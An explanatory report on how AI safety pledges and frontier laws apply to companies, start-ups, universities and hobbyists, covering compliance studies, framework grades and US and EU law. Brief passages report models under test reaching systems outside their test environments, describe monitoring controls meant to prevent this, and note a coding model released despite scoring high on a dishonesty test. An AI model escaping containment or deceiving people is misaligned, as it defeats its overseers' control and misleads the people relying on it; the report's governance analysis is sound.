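# Non-government AI developers and the enforcement of safety norms

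## Who develops AI outside government, and what safety norms apply to them?

Most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from outside government. A non-government developer is any company, university, non-profit, group or individual outside government that trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A safety norm is a shared expectation that these developers should handle risk by testing a model for dangerous abilities, putting safeguards on it, protecting it from theft, or disclosing what they found. Safety norms can be voluntary pledges or legal duties.

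The norms mostly concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier developers build the most capable of these models. Pledges and laws have focused on these developers, although they make up a very small part of the field.

### How developers make and change a model

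A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units that pass signals to one another. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that scale those signals and so determine the output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training. In pre-training, the first stage, they run the network on a very large body of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights until it predicts that data well. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring outputs. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model from where the original developer stopped.

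Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute matters to regulators partly because outsiders can estimate it. Several laws use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Analysts can still roughly estimate compute from the type of hardware and how the developer used it.

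A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what protections it will apply if the tests point to one. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

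### Five kinds of developer

Non-government AI developers differ in what they do with their model weights and what they can afford. They fall into five groups: frontier companies with closed models, companies that release open weights, downstream modifiers and start-ups, universities and non-profits, and individuals or distributed groups.

A frontier company with closed models keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to the models, often through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to them. OpenAI has the most computing power of these companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale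 of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so even some of the richest developers depend on suppliers.

Companies that release open weights let anyone download, run and alter their models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The investor Tunguz compares it with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. The largest open models are mostly Chinese. From January to July 2026, the largest Chinese open release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while in five of those seven months no American one reached 130 billion, according to theCUBE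 Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but they do indicate capital and engineering skill. Open-weight developers can build general-purpose models that trail the best closed ones by some months.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight labs report trouble raising money from investors because anyone can copy their product. Larger firms can earn the money back elsewhere. Nvidia and AMD, for example, publish open models that demonstrate their chips. Companies can also combine open and closed releases, as OpenAI and Google do by selling closed models and releasing smaller open ones.

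A downstream modifier alters a model that another developer trained. Many are start-ups, and some change the model extensively. In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco maker of programming tools, released Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers first continued pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. They spent most of that stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks, before moving on to reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute to modify Kimi as Moonshot had used to make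 it.

Cursor's parent company was valued at $29.3 billion at the time, VentureBeat reported, far more than an ordinary start-up. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) gives the price as $60 billion. The deal gave Cursor access to what its announcement called the largest fleet of AI processors in the world (Cursor, 2026). Within five months, a downstream modifier had become part of a frontier company, and a rule that classified developers once a year could have missed the change.

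Universities and non-profits have far less compute than companies and tend to publish more of their work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, makes the Olmo models. Its Olmo 3.1 Think has about 32 billion parameters, and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI describe the two models' results as comparable on several benchmarks and credit Ai2's careful selection and cleaning of training data. That description is somewhat generous to Olmo. On the 2025 mathematics competition they use as an example, their chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and more than 91% for Grok 4. A well-run institute can therefore train a capable model from scratch, but not one at the frontier.

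Individuals and distributed groups can't pay for a frontier training run, so they mostly work on models that others have released. They share models and data on Hugging Face, a public repository with 13 million users in 2025. Typical work includes fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose, or quantising it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Some of this work can be done on a good laptop. Constellation Research, quoting the platform's summer 2026 report, names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google.

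### Few developers at the top, many below

The AI Index counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation. Of the 95 from 2025 in the published chapter, companies made 87 (91.6%), universities made one on their own and five with industry, and two came from other sources. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford HAI have since revised the country totals upwards, to 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Hedlin cites the same count and gives France and the United Kingdom one each. A model with authors in two countries can count twice. By design, the selection leaves out nearly everything small developers do, so these figures describe the field's leading models and do not measure its overall size.

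Access to computing power explains much of the concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading AI chips. A developer that wants to train a frontier model has to buy or rent a large share of this computing power from the few firms that sell it.

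Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI chips. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of the world total of roughly 17 million. Other companies and their customers use the rest. Scarce hardware therefore keeps most developers from training the largest models, but does much less to stop them from modifying one.

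More developers can work below the frontier, because once a company has paid for training and published the weights, copying the model costs almost nothing and adapting it costs little. TheCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. More than 151,000 models were derived from Qwen alone, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These shares are probably less precise than they look, because the dataset covers only the 200 most-downloaded models each week, about half of all downloads, and automated systems inflate the counts.

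Use is much more concentrated than production. About 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of the downloads, and most of the others have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

A regulator can list the frontier companies on one page, and they have offices, revenue and reputations to lose. Their work is harder to inspect. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and 45 were available only through an API. Models from smaller developers are often open to inspection, but there are too many of them, and their makers may be hard to identify. No public body could examine 200 new Qwen derivatives a day. Because downloads are concentrated, an authority that watched the popular models would see most of what people use. That would help with harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but very little against someone who modifies a model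 in private to plan an attack, because nobody else needs to use that model.

### Coverage, detection and consequence

A safety norm can be effective for a given developer only if it binds that developer (coverage), someone would notice a breach (detection), and something would happen once the breach was noticed (consequence).

Who and what a safety norm covers depends on how it is drafted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine bills, codes and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, shows wide variation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have bound auditors and providers of computing power. Most of the American texts apply only above a high level of training compute, and some add cost or revenue tests. A text has a coverage gap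 if it does not reach a developer, model or activity that could cause the harm in question.

Composer 2 illustrates the difficulty of enforcing safety norms, although nothing suggests that Cursor broke any safety rule. Moonshot trained the base model in China, and Cursor then supplied most of the compute in the United States. A rule that assigns duties to "the developer" has to specify which company must test the finished product, or each may assume that the other has done it. The public learned of the Kimi base because users spotted references to it and pressed Cursor for an explanation. If a rule had required Cursor to disclose the base model, enforcement would have depended on users noticing the omission. A fine that a company worth $29 billion would take seriously would have no effect on an anonymous developer with no assets, whose work other people have already copied.

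There are more systematic ways to detect violations. Many of the schemes in the CSIS comparison require developers to report serious incidents, and most protect whistleblowers (employees who disclose wrongdoing). The schemes agree less on third-party audits, in which an independent body checks a developer's safety claims. Under SB 53, developers need only disclose whether they used one, while Illinois has approved a bill that makes audits compulsory. All of these tools depend on the developer being an organisation with staff, records and a product on the market, whereas a hobbyist has no employees who could report wrongdoing.

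### Pledges and laws

A voluntary pledge binds only the developers that make it. The best-known example, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, has 20 signatories. Detecting violations depends largely on what the signatories publish about themselves. A company that breaks a pledge may lose the trust of customers, staff or governments, but the pledge itself imposes no penalty. However, pledges are quick to adopt and easy to revise, and they can apply across borders without a treaty.

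A legislature decides who is bound by a law, whether or not they agree to it. The state can demand information from them and punish violations, but in principle only within its jurisdiction. Passing or amending a law also takes time, and the field changes quickly. Cursor, for example, went from start-up to subsidiary in a few months.

Voluntary commitments and laws on AI safety have grown similar in content. Four duties recur across the schemes that CSIS examined: to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. American states have enacted bills that resemble existing industry practice, while more demanding ones have failed. The new laws therefore make compulsory some of what leading companies had already promised, and each company still writes much of its own framework. Government schemes can also be voluntary, such as the one that a US executive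 order of June 2026 set up to give federal officials access to models before release. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law.

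## Do developers keep safety promises that nobody can enforce?

Since 2023 large AI companies have signed several joint safety pledges, usually at a government's invitation. None carries a penalty. In the one study that scored a pledge item by item, companies had on average published evidence of keeping about half their promises. They were more reliable on promises that required little of them and that everyone could see than on promises that might delay a product.

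Almost all the evidence comes from the pledges of 2023 and 2024. The two newest pledges, from September and December 2026, are too recent for anyone to have measured compliance.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group the commitments under safety, security and public trust. On safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers deliberately try to make them misbehave, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights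 and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The promises on public trust included labelling AI-generated audio and images, reporting what models can and cannot do, and researching risks to society.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Mistral, the leading French developer, did not sign. Neither did xAI, now the AI arm of SpaceX, or any Chinese company.

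In the more specific Seoul commitments of May 2024, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025, and then to follow it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The Seoul list is more international than the White House one. It includes Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models. Cursor did not sign either, so the pledge covered neither of the companies that trained Composer 2. Chinese developers have also made their own promises. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,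 an online index of company frameworks, links to a Carnegie article on how closely those promises resemble the Seoul text.

### The two pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour and keep it from breaking into other computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor assesses them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

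Although Trump called the accord "morally binding", the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). No Chinese or European developer signed either. Press reports say that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and then drafted the accord, which would mean that one of the companies it covers wrote its terms.

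The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies and the White House agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

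The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are much more general. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. Two of the ten principles are that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Each principle comes with practical implications. One, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI played a part in a very serious decision that affects them, for example in health care, education or the courts. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a company is prudent, but they could check whether it offers such an appeal.

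It is unclear who has signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists the same companies and Amazon, but only as participants in the work. Meta and SpaceX do not appear by name, although the foundation's list ends with "other major technology companies". The foundation states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads an international association for safe AI, welcomed them but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens.

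### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between a pledge and a law. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU whether or not they sign, with additional duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show this by other means.

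Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories with systemic-risk models must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. For example, the framework must define measurable levels of danger for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Seoul text left such choices to the company.

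The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's list of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller firms had signed all of it. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

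| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code (August 2025) | White House accord 2026 | Dumfries 2026 (named participant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | All | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes | No |
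| Mistral | No | Yes | All | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | None | No | No |

Only three frontier developers appear in every column. Meta signed all the American and Seoul pledges but rejected the Code, the only text backed by a legal duty. No universities, volunteer groups or individuals appear on the American or Seoul lists, because governments invited only companies and a few large research institutes.

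### What companies did about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether companies keep a pledge. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

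The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Nvidia scored 50.0%, and five companies tied at 36.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only months before the cut-off.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the others. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months probably do not explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights was barely relevant to them.

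If that is right, a high score does not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models and published the results without it. For comparison, the study has no scores for companies that did not sign, or for the signatories before they signed.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Labelling AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored only 34.4%. Protecting model weights scored lowest, with eleven companies at zero and none at full marks. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one must be correct, because with eleven zeros and no perfect score the average could not exceed 21%.

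These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish proof, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Companies therefore probably did more to protect weights than the 17% score indicates. But the need for secrecy does not justify all of the missing disclosures, since at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each security indicator.

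Elsewhere the scoring was generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This generosity was hard to avoid because a promise to "protect children" could mean many things, and nobody had defined how much would be enough.

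An earlier check using a different method had a similar result. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The journalist found progress on red-teaming and labelling, but less on information sharing and the reporting of flaws by outsiders.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

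The Seoul pledge is easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR had listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

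xAI met the deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders. Its full version appeared in August 2025, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. METR named the same twelve companies in December 2025, so the other eight were by then about ten months overdue. Some of them had an excuse for missing the original date. Officials did not add the later signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) until 7 February 2025, days before the summit.

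The pledge probably caused some companies to write frameworks. A few had them before Seoul, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and seven months later there were twelve. Nobody can say how many of the new ones would have appeared anyway, but setting a deadline and naming the signatories seem to have helped.

The twelve documents differ considerably in what they promise. All of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections). Only eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and has neither a capability threshold nor a condition for stopping. Cohere has kept its promise to publish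 a framework, but readers learn little from it about what the company would do with a dangerous model.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and measures risks, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

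Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was largest for governance, where combining the best practices would give 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new scientific research, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

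Many of the promises in the frameworks are also worded so loosely that an outsider can rarely show that a company has broken them. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Some measure risk by comparison with their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

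SaferAI graded only companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well without following its framework, and a company that was careful in practice could still score badly. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% predates February 2026, when the company rewrote its framework and dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

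The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is broader. The version that Stelling and colleagues describe uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers many safety practices besides frameworks, so it can take some account of companies' conduct as well as their documents. However, each company's overall grade combines very different things, so good research can offset weak safeguards. The highest grade in both 2025 editions was a C+. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so companies have some reason to regard it as a critic.

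Watchtower, a tracker run by an advocacy group, the Midas Project, comes closest to measuring whether companies do what their frameworks promise. It records changes to company policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher, who writes for the group, describes several, including one by xAI. The company's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That exemption is hard to defend, because coding models often act with little supervision, and a dishonest one could do more damage there than in a chat.

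The other cases are less clear. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. Google first answered that its earlier evaluations still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether its framework required further safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

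Watchtower's staff look for failures and do not count the promises that companies keep, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. Several of its cases also depend on how one reads a company's wording, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model goes on sale.

### Which promises companies keep most often

According to the White House scores, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all but Apple reported which uses were inappropriate. Companies have a commercial reason to describe a model's abilities, because customers want to know what it can do before they buy it. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because each had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

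Only seven companies belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and joining a forum is much easier than sharing anything through it. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government, by letting the institute test their models. Only these two had red-teamed for every kind of risk that the commitment listed, and only Anthropic reported a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

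Part of this pattern comes from the method, because researchers who rely on public documents will find more evidence for promises that produce them. A company with an excellent internal security programme would score zero if it published nothing about it. The method cannot explain the xAI case, where both the limit and the test result were public, or Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. In both cases the promise would have stopped or delayed a model.

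Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described how a strict promise can also distort testing. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders can't easily confirm that, because the company both runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

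Precise promises also put companies at a disadvantage because violations are easier to detect. Outsiders could catch xAI only because it had named a test and a number. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" is much less likely to appear in a tracker of violations. Counts of broken promises therefore tend to favor companies that make vague promises, so they are best read alongside a measure of how much each company promised, such as SaferAI's.

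### The case for pledges

Supporters of pledges can argue, first, that developers can adopt them quickly. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. The accord of 29 September already included a promise to prevent this. Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed federal legislation, so there was probably no realistic federal alternative. Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters as "a start".

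Speed is less useful if customers and journalists cannot see what companies have agreed to, because they then cannot hold the companies to it. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had not released the text by 10 September.

Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can use one approach in several countries. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued, in Gallagher's summary, that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. This is a reasonable argument for leaving technical details to experts, but a less convincing one for letting each company revise its promises whenever it likes. Stelling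 and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has sensibly updated a commitment or backed away from it.

The strongest evidence in favour of pledges is that several have become the basis for law. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code contain similar requirements. Legislators could require frameworks more easily because leading companies already had them and could not credibly call them impossible. The accord of September 2026 also acknowledges that its measures may eventually become law.

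When a law punishes companies for breaking their own safety promises but sets few requirements for what those promises must contain, the safest course for a company is to promise less. Shortly before SB 53, one such law, took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the state could not enforce and the company could change, as it did in February 2026.

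Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what each company must do, fit the promise to the company's role, and require evidence that the public can check. The new accord states what companies must do more exactly than the 2023 commitments did, since each of the six companies must hire an auditor by 1 January 2027. However, it does not settle what standard the auditor will apply, and its published deadlines do not cover the release of the findings.

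## Which developers do frontier AI laws leave out?

Laws can bind developers that never signed a pledge, but the frontier AI laws passed so far apply to very few developers. California, New York and Illinois regulate only those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, has no revenue test and can extend those duties to smaller models case by case. Nearly all start-ups, universities and individuals fall below the three states' compute threshold, as would a rich company that made a dangerous model without a very large training run.

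### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. California's law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialised model, such as one trained only on protein sequences, therefore probably falls outside the law however much compute its training used.

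A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, and has itself used or intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because its own compute use would be too small.

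A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich company cannot avoid the stricter duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer also must not punish or silence employees responsible for handling safety incidents who disclose a serious danger. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short transparency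 report. The report has seven items, none of which requires testing the model for dangerous abilities: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use.

Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarise the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

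The law's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never published a transparency report would be breaking the law, but the Attorney General could not seek those penalties against it.

### New York and Illinois

An amended version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes this version as final. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as SB 53 and divides the duties in nearly the same way. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay for its work.

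Under the original version of the RAISE Act, a model counted only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also narrowed the group of large developers by replacing a compute-based definition with California's revenue test. A start-up that has spent heavily on compute but sells little may now have only the lighter duties.

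Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Act also exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. This exemption has little effect for now, because universities cannot afford training runs anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

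Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law has the same two tests but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, a version that preceded the final Act, sets 1 January 2028 as the start of both the audits and the duty to publish a framework (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

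The New York and Illinois texts define a "person" to include individuals and groups acting together. A volunteer collective could therefore be a frontier developer in either state, but the cost of the compute keeps volunteers out of that category.

None of the three laws lets a regulator extend the rules to a model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. New York's office and the Illinois emergency agency can also recommend changes. New York's office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the text does not mention changing who counts as a frontier developer.

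### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a lower tier that covers far more developers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although some open models are exempt from some of these duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

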